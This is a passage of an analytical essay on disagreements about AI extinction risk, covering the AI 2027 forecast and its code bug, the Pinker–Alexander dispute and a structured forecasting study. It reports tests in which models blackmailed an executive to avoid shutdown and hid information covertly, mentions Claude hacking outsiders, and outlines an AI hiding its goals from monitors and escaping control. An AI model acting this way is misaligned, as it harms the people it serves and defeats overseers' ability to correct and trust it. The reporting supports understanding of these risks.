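MIRI's side can point to tests in which models understood a rule and broke it. In an experiment Anthropic published in June 2025, models managed email for an invented company and learned that an executive was about to shut them down and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of trials. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and did it anyway. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and Anthropic said it had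 not seen this behavior in real use. But the 2026 incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders happened outside staged tests.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported more direct evidence about scheming. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as hiding information from its users, in 13% of their tests. Special training reduced this to 0.4%, but also made the model more likely to notice that it was being tested, which may account for some of the improvement. A rate of 13% is hard to reconcile with the idea that deception almost never arises by itself. But Belrose and Pope were writing about a lasting plan to seize power, and hiding information in a test is much less than that.

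None of these models was the superintelligence that the early texts described, so each side can dismiss the results unfavorable to it as irrelevant. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues more broadly that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute.

### How AI 2027 arrived at its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gave critics much more to test. Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger, wrote the main text with Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, and three others. In its month-by-month story, AI takes over coding in March 2027, becomes superintelligent later that year and then, in one of two endings, kills everyone. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and the psychologist Steven Pinker has since used the scenario in a quarrel with Alexander.

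The scenario came with a forecast of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the forecast's two methods started from METR's measure of an AI's "time horizon". An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The method set the horizon at 15 minutes in early 2025 and had it double after 4.5 months.

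The forecasters then had to decide how long later doublings would take. They gave substantial weight to two possibilities, that doublings would keep taking the same time and that each would take 10% less time than the one before. The total time for *n* doublings in the second case is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

| Time horizon reached | Months if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months if each takes 10% less time |
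|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (5 doublings) | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 256 hours, about 1.5 months of work (10 doublings) | 45 | 29.3 |
| About 130 years of work (20 doublings) | 90 | 39.5 |
| Infinite | Never | 45 |

Eli Lifland, one of the main forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years, while a colleague thought 1.5 months would be enough. On the accelerating curve, this disagreement changes the forecast date for a superhuman coder by less than a year. The forecasters also assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, which brought every date forward.

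### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a long examination of the model and its code. The physicist pointed out that the accelerating curve reaches infinity after 45 months whatever the starting horizon. A Reddit user had changed that horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026.

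The forecasters replied, in the LessWrong copy of their *Response to titotal's critique*, that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable. This fairly answers the nanosecond test but doesn't show that the curve is right. Lifland later estimated how hard each doubling should be without looking at what his estimates would imply. He found the curve too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones, but kept it because he couldn't find a better one that was equally simple.

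titotal's most consequential finding came from running the model backward. The code implied that AI research in 2022 had moved at about 0.6 times the speed it would have had without AI help. That makes no sense, and it contradicted a forecaster's own guess that AI tools had sped up progress by 3 to 30% since then.

The cause was a small mistake in how the code calculated research speed between two dates. Lifland set research speed at 1.1 times normal at the start and 8.5 times normal once a superhuman coder existed. For the halfway point, the code multiplied those two numbers and took the square root, which gives 3.06. He had meant to do this with only the speed above normal, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87. The mistake made research accelerate much too early.

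Other faults concerned presentation. The second method fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the simulation used dates chosen by the forecasters instead of that curve. Alexander and Kokotajlo later used a graph on the website to suggest that new AI models were fitting their prediction, but the graph did not come from the forecasting model. Its caption gave the reduction per doubling as 15% instead of 10%.

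titotal also drew six curves that could each claim to fit METR's data if one accepted some argument for ignoring certain points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

The critique also contained an error. In it, titotal accused the forecasters of leaving the chosen RE-Bench dates out of their write-up and called this the write-up's clearest falsehood, but the dates were in a table. titotal apologized for using the word "falsehood" but maintained that the text was misleading.

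### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it came out, and he and Kokotajlo soon replied in a comment. They promised titotal $500 under a bounty program they had already advertised, and agreed to drop one of their arguments for acceleration. They had reasoned that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and titotal had shown that this would make recent progress look faster than it was. At first they said the critique would not significantly move their median, the date by which they gave the event a 50% chance of happening. They later edited the comment to say that it might.

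A full reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, followed in December. Fixing the research-speed bug alone pushed the simpler method's median nine months later. With that fix, a few of the forecasters' own, and corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, who also received $500, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The forecasters apologized for the graph, reported a second bug in it that titotal had missed, and added a warning that the forecast relied heavily on intuition.

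The forecasters did not accept that the model was bad. They argued that people can't avoid guessing about AI when they make long-term plans, such as whether to go to law school, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal instead recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agreed, but thought such plans should allow for AI arriving soon.

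Lifland had hesitated over the warning. He wrote in the comments that it might lead readers outside the rationalist community to dismiss the forecast as useless, but added that this concern "might be motivated reasoning". His hesitation resembles that of scientists who hold back findings because they fear the public will misuse them. Another commenter was torn about the critique because AI 2027 had been "good propaganda if nothing else". Someone replied that people with real reasons for a belief shouldn't need to mislead anyone about it, and the commenter withdrew the phrasing.

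Fewer people speculated about motives in this dispute than in the disputes about working at AI companies. titotal's headline was harsh, and *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praised the critique's substance but objected to the word "bad". But titotal also called the forecasters helpful, kind and open to criticism. The forecasters attributed their unclear passages to a lack of polish and treated the critique as work worth paying for.

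### How the dates have moved

AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writers began work on it. By the time they published, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2030. The website did not explain this difference on its front page until November 2025, when a note said that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were later. Readers who took the title as a central estimate made an understandable mistake.

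| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 | Early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The first dates therefore moved later and the more recent ones earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the scenario, announced the change in April and remarked that the group had promised to update in both directions. The last row is the most dramatic because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone. Such an AI would be so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without it.

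The group has also graded its own predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than predicted, but the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, was 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the scenario's schedule, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the faulty graph, which was the forecast's most widely shared picture.

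By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace. It counted the mid-2026 prediction about China as a miss because the Chinese government did not appear to have merged its companies' AI projects. Forecasters who grade themselves can choose flattering measures, but the project published a spreadsheet of its predictions and results that others can check.

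METR's November report on Anthropic then surprised them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, a level the scenario did not reach until five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4%. The group's model now placed AI's speedup of research too late, whereas its original code had placed it too early.

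Even if a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as the scenario predicted, the original code was still wrong because it had the square root in the wrong place. The new forecast also depends heavily on METR's uncertain estimate, and the forecasters warned that they had written the forecast quickly and might have made errors. But titotal had advised against basing plans on such forecasts, and anyone who therefore ignored the possibility of rapid progress in 2026 was poorly prepared for it.

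### Why the code was easier to correct

titotal and the forecasters could run the same program and look at the same impossible figure for 2022. Once Lifland knew what the code did, he could compare it with what he had intended, fix it and measure the effect. Nobody had to agree on whether the model was any good or whether the graph was misleading. The whole process took about six months, including a long delay before the full reply.

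There is no way to test what Yudkowsky would have said about GPT-4 when he wrote his 2007 essay. He and Barnett can both quote the texts accurately and still disagree. Yudkowsky knows better than anyone what he meant, but Barnett was also asking what the texts had led readers to expect, and Yudkowsky's memory can't settle that question.

The AI 2027 dispute also included a question of this second kind, whether doublings get faster, and criticism did not bring the two sides together on it. The forecasters had originally given faster doublings a 45% chance, and by December 2025 they thought they should have given a higher one.

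Pride and reputation may also have mattered. The forecasters could admit a bug and still maintain their main point, that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. MIRI would have had more to lose by accepting Barnett's reading, because its early arguments are a large part of why people take its warnings seriously. Fear of extinction doesn't explain the difference in their responses, since Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky share it.

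Predictions with dates are easier to check than old arguments, but the newest ones may still be impossible to test. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, provided that nobody deliberately slows its development. In the same post, they called for an urgent pause or slowdown. If governments and companies take that advice, nobody will be able to test the forecast.

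## The quarrel between Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander, and an experiment in structured disagreement

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, spent the autumn of 2026 quarreling publicly with Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist who thinks most stories about AI killing everyone are preposterous. They had admired each other for years. Pinker (2021), in *A typical essay by Scott Alexander is deeper, better reasoned, better referenced*, rated Alexander's essays above 99% of the opinion pieces in mainstream media. Alexander had defended Pinker in an earlier essay, reproduced on the quotation page *Steven Pinker*. When some readers told him they had lost all respect for Pinker over AI, he answered that respect was the wrong thing to worry about, and that they should treat Pinker as a "black box" that produced arguments and judge the arguments.

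### The challenge and the first two letters

On September 20, Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a debate "anywhere, anytime". In a second post that day, he accused Pinker of making or sharing personal attacks, including claims that people fear AI only because they are male, that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy, and that they should be laughed out of the room.

Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026), where he compared the challenge to a duel and said he would fire his pistol into the ground. He thought debates with an audience vote reward clever put-downs and depend on who turns up, and that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead. He apologized for any inadvertent offense and praised Alexander's integrity, but he stood by the word "preposterous". He also said he had never publicly disagreed with Alexander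 or called him names.

This denial didn't quite answer the accusation. Alexander had complained about what Pinker said or shared about people who fear AI, and Pinker replied that he had not attacked Alexander, so both could be right. A dated list of Pinker's posts would separate what he wrote from what he only shared, but readers would still have to decide how much responsibility people have for articles they pass on before judging whether sharing an insult is dishonorable.

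Alexander (2026) replied on October 6 in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said that finding it had never been his purpose. He wrote that he thought Pinker's writing on AI was dishonorable and that, because California law forbids duels, he had wanted to read Pinker's words to him on stage and "watch [him] squirm". He was partly joking, but his wish seems similar to what Ståhl and colleagues found in their studies, where people who moralized rationality also wanted to see irrational thinkers punished. Alexander answered Pinker's four arguments before questioning his honor, so readers could use the first part of the letter whatever they thought of the second.

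### Pinker's doubts about AI progress

Pinker argued, among other things, that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system solves some problems well and others badly, and it can know only what observation and experiment reveal. Alexander replied that he needed only the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3, and that if models keep getting smarter in that sense, they will eventually pass humans. He added that different mental abilities tend to go together in rats and primates as well as people, and that the AI models best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics.

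Alexander then went through Pinker's record. By his account, Pinker had doubted since 2019, around the time of GPT-2, that AI would become much more capable. In 2022 the two men joined a group discussion about whether larger models would overcome GPT-3's mistakes. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* describes Pinker as more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and Alexander and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as more impressed by its abilities. GPT-3 had failed, for example, to say how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another. Alexander expected later models to get such questions right, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker said of the technology, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

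The 2022 guess was wrong. GPT-4 could count the trophies, and Alexander notes that an internal OpenAI model has since solved Navier–Stokes, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. The 2023 remark allowed for some improvement, but it has also held up poorly, because on METR's measure the length of the tasks that AI can complete has roughly kept doubling.

These failures are a good reason to discount Pinker's judgment about what AI won't be able to do. They are a weaker reason to discount his view on extinction, because he also argues that a more intelligent system need not want power. Someone could have predicted every advance since 2019 and still agree with that argument. Alexander's successful predictions were also about what AI can do, and they don't show that it will kill anyone.

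Readers of the Alignment Forum's copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* had suggested an innocent explanation for Pinker's views, which was that he might not know some of the relevant ideas. A self-described huge fan was saddened that he had argued about AI for years without showing much familiarity with ideas such as instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. An AI could therefore seek power without any lust for domination. Another reader thought Pinker might simply not have read about the idea.

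### Six steps to extinction

Pinker (2026) published a much longer answer, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, on November 23. He applied Alexander's imagined question, "Really? *Really?*", to the ending of AI 2027 in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. He pointed out that Alexander had put the chance of human extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three.

Pinker was less careful about dates. He wrote that Alexander had given no date for extinction, but that the authors' most likely year was 2027, about six weeks away. In the passage Pinker had just quoted, humanity dies in mid-2030. The authors had meant 2027 as the most likely year for AI to match human abilities, so a reader could easily think they had predicted extinction by the following year.

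Pinker's main argument was about probability. 网易's *AI真的会毁灭人类吗？* (2026), a Chinese adaptation of the essay, gives six things that he thinks would all have to happen:

1. Someone builds an AI with superhuman powers of invention.
2. The AI adopts the goal of killing every human.
3. It hides this goal from the engineers who test and monitor it, and escapes their control.
4. It gets the physical means to kill more than 8 billion people, including those on islands and in submarines.
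5. It overcomes resistance at every stage from governments, armies, health systems and other AIs.
6. It carries out the whole plan without a serious mistake.

For the total to reach 30%, each step would need a probability of about 82%, because 0.82 to the sixth power is about 0.30. At 50% for each step, the total would be under 2%.

This is a useful check on a vivid story, since each added detail makes the story easier to picture but less likely to be true. But the steps depend on one another. An AI that could invent new weapons and deceive its makers would also be better at overcoming resistance. If the first step has a probability of 80%, the second 50%, and each of the other four 90% once the earlier ones have happened, the probability of all six is 26%, within Alexander's range. Step 5 also overlaps with steps 3, 4 and 6, so multiplying all of them may count the same obstacle twice. And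 some of the scenarios Pinker criticizes don't need step 2. In one, waste heat from the AI's factories boils the oceans, killing people as a side effect.

The two men therefore disagree about particular numbers, most obviously the chance that a very capable AI would develop goals incompatible with human survival. Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). That is a reasonable complaint about false precision, but someone who calls extinction preposterous is also giving a rough probability.

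### What the two men conceded

Pinker apologized for offense he had not intended, and Alexander said he felt a little bad about the podcasters and debating societies who had pestered Pinker after the challenge. Alexander also accepted Pinker's criticism of live debates and agreed that AI progress will level off eventually, though he saw no reason to expect this before AI passes humans. None of this addressed the main question. On a November 27 podcast, Pinker was still asking where the estimates of extinction came from. Shermer (2026), in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, introduced the podcast with the same question.

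Pinker and Alexander may disagree less in practice than their insults suggest. Robbins, who read both men's long pieces and then wrote a satirical verdict in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, noticed that both think AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. By Robbins's account, Alexander would want a permanent ban on minds smarter than humans if alignment research failed, so the two agree about a ban only for now. Pinker is reassured that AI depends on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. Observers can partly check whether people are doing so by tracking which decisions companies and governments let AI systems make without approval.

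The public record of Pinker's forecasts damaged his case more than the charge of dishonor did, and Alexander could have published that record without the duel.

### The theory that the warnings were a campaign

People who fear AI also faced such accusations that autumn, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, Ough (2026) describes the researcher Parker Thayer's theory that Coxon's posts were the start of a "VERY sophisticated and well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. Elon Musk, who owns a frontier AI company, agreed and used the term "psy op".

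Thayer had three pieces of evidence. People worried about AI had spread Coxon's posts in the first few minutes. Some of them belonged to funding networks supported by Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who are also investors in Anthropic. The resignation also came around the time a radical AI bill was introduced.

The investments are real, but they fit the theory badly because an investor in Anthropic would lose a great deal of money if Congress regulated AI "into oblivion", as Thayer put it. People who already shared Coxon's fears also had reason to repost him without being paid. The timing could have been deliberate, but someone who believes a warning has reason to publish it when lawmakers are paying attention. Payments to Coxon or messages planning the posts would be much stronger evidence, like the emails that showed Monsanto organizing critics of the Séralini study.

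Some of the attacks on Coxon contained plain errors, and a fellow skeptic pointed them out. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) calls talk of extinction by 2030 absurd, but he begins by saying that people lied about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. He also rejects the claim that Coxon was an entry-level employee, since Coxon had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. These corrections are especially credible because they helped someone Marcus disagreed with. Marcus thinks Coxon was in a position to report what people inside the companies believed, but not to judge all of his own claims about extinction.

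A broader version of the theory is that AI companies spread fear for profit. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, Pitcher (2026) complains that someone from the industry predicts doom whenever AI drops out of the news, because "it pays them to have the scare stories out there". In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes extinction as a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Comparing the dates of the warnings with the amount of news coverage would test Pitcher's version, but he offers no such comparison.

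Alexander (2026) answered on October 15 in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He distinguished three supposed motives for the warnings: to make the product sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, and to win regulations that only large companies could meet. He argued that the warnings did not come mainly from people with these motives. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Several people had also given up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it.

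The dates are the best evidence that Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, did not invent his fears about AI to sell shares in the company. In October 2013, according to a 62-page record, he took part in a discussion about superintelligence destroying humanity. OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist yet, and he did not work in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee and years before Anthropic was founded, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between companies and hoped they would cooperate.

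Alexander's case has weaker parts. He describes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, as unaffiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google until he resigned to speak about the danger. Alexander also remarks in parentheses that Yann LeCun, another pioneer, runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, which is odd in an essay against explaining people's views by their money. And Amodei's early sincerity doesn't show that Anthropic never uses its warnings to its advantage, because a company can believe in a danger and still lobby for the version of a safety law that suits it best.

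Matthew Petti, writing in Reason, offered an explanation that contradicts the profit theory. He thought many researchers at AI companies and many of their critics sincerely hold an "almost religious belief" that superintelligence will replace humanity. He was still attributing a motive, but one that would make the researchers mistaken rather than dishonest. His argument that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of an unaccountable monopoly was more useful, because lawmakers can examine a bill for that effect without asking what its supporters believe.

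### The theory that the backlash was a campaign

Tyler Johnston directed the accusation back at the accusers. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article in Model Republic, Johnston (2026) used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets from the weeks around Coxon's resignation. Johnston sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Each became much more common immediately after Coxon resigned.

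Many of the busiest accounts belonged to people tied to the White House, the AI industry or political groups that oppose regulation. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which also funds some of that political work. Johnston concluded that the charge of running a coordinated campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

This is better evidence than Thayer's, because it covers weeks of posts instead of a few minutes and because some of the groups exist to influence AI policy. But it has similar gaps. Coxon's posts had 173 million views, so a surge of criticism would have followed even without coordination. Johnston also began by looking for accounts promoting the attacks, so the sample can't show what share of all critics had industry ties. A search for accounts that praised Coxon would presumably have found many with ties to safety funders. Johnston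 acknowledged that those groups are well funded and deserve skepticism too, and that some prolific critics had no known connection to the industry.

Thayer and Johnston both found financial links and amplification, but neither found that the people posting disbelieved what they wrote. The links are a reason to check a claim before repeating it. Marcus showed that one such claim, that Coxon was a junior employee, takes little time to check.

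### Eight weeks of organized disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to improve predictions, had already tried a calmer way of arguing about AI. In spring 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree investigate their disagreement together. Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 as "Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk".

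They recruited 22 people. The concerned group consisted of 11 experts on AI or its risks, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. The skeptical group had two such experts and nine superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and discussed them online and in video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

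The institute asked everyone how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which civilization could not recover.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times as high as the skeptics' at the start and still about 170 times as high at the end. Many participants said the arguments they heard were not why they changed their estimates.

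The gap does not seem to come from misunderstanding, since members of each group could summarize the other's arguments well. In this, the skeptics differed from Pinker as Alignment Forum readers imagined him, as someone who had never come across the case for worry. The two groups also agreed that AI would very likely outperform humans in most economically important work by 2100.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the longer-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who wanted to see dangerous behavior and not only theories about it, while its absence would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have progressed for several more years without the danger appearing.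 But even this question would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average, or roughly one percentage point out of more than twenty.

The remaining disagreement came from deeper assumptions. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many steps, much as Pinker does. The concerned group gave those arguments more weight and started from the observation that many species died out after humans arrived. The groups also disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

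The gap was much smaller when the institute asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being over the next thousand years. The median skeptic said 30%, and the median concerned participant said 40%. People who seem to disagree about whether AI is dangerous may therefore disagree mostly about how soon the danger will come and whether anyone will survive it.

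### What persistent disagreement says about honesty

The study was small, and its participants were not typical of people who argue about AI in public. They had agreed to cooperate, they had no audience, and few of the skeptics had careers that depended on the answer. Open Philanthropy, which was itself worried about AI, paid for the project and helped choose the concerned group. A larger study with engineers from AI companies might have different results.

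Later results also gave the skeptics reason for humility. In an earlier tournament, run by the same institute in 2022, superforecasters put the chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Like Pinker, both groups had underestimated the technology, superforecasters more than experts. But the institute found that people who made better short-term forecasts did not consistently give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk, so the results did not show which side was right about that risk.

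The experiment is still informative about motives, because it shows how far apart honest people can remain after hearing each other out. Suppose 10% of an advocate's critics are in bad faith and never change their minds. If the advocate assumes that only one honest critic in ten would still disagree after a full discussion, he will think a critic who still disagrees is 53% likely to be in bad faith. If he assumes that nine in ten would, the figure is 11%, barely above the original 10%. The medians in the study suggest that the second assumption is much closer to the truth, at least for disagreements about extinction. Anyone who wants to show that Pinker or an AI safety campaigner is dishonest would need other evidence, such as a statement he knew was false when he made it.
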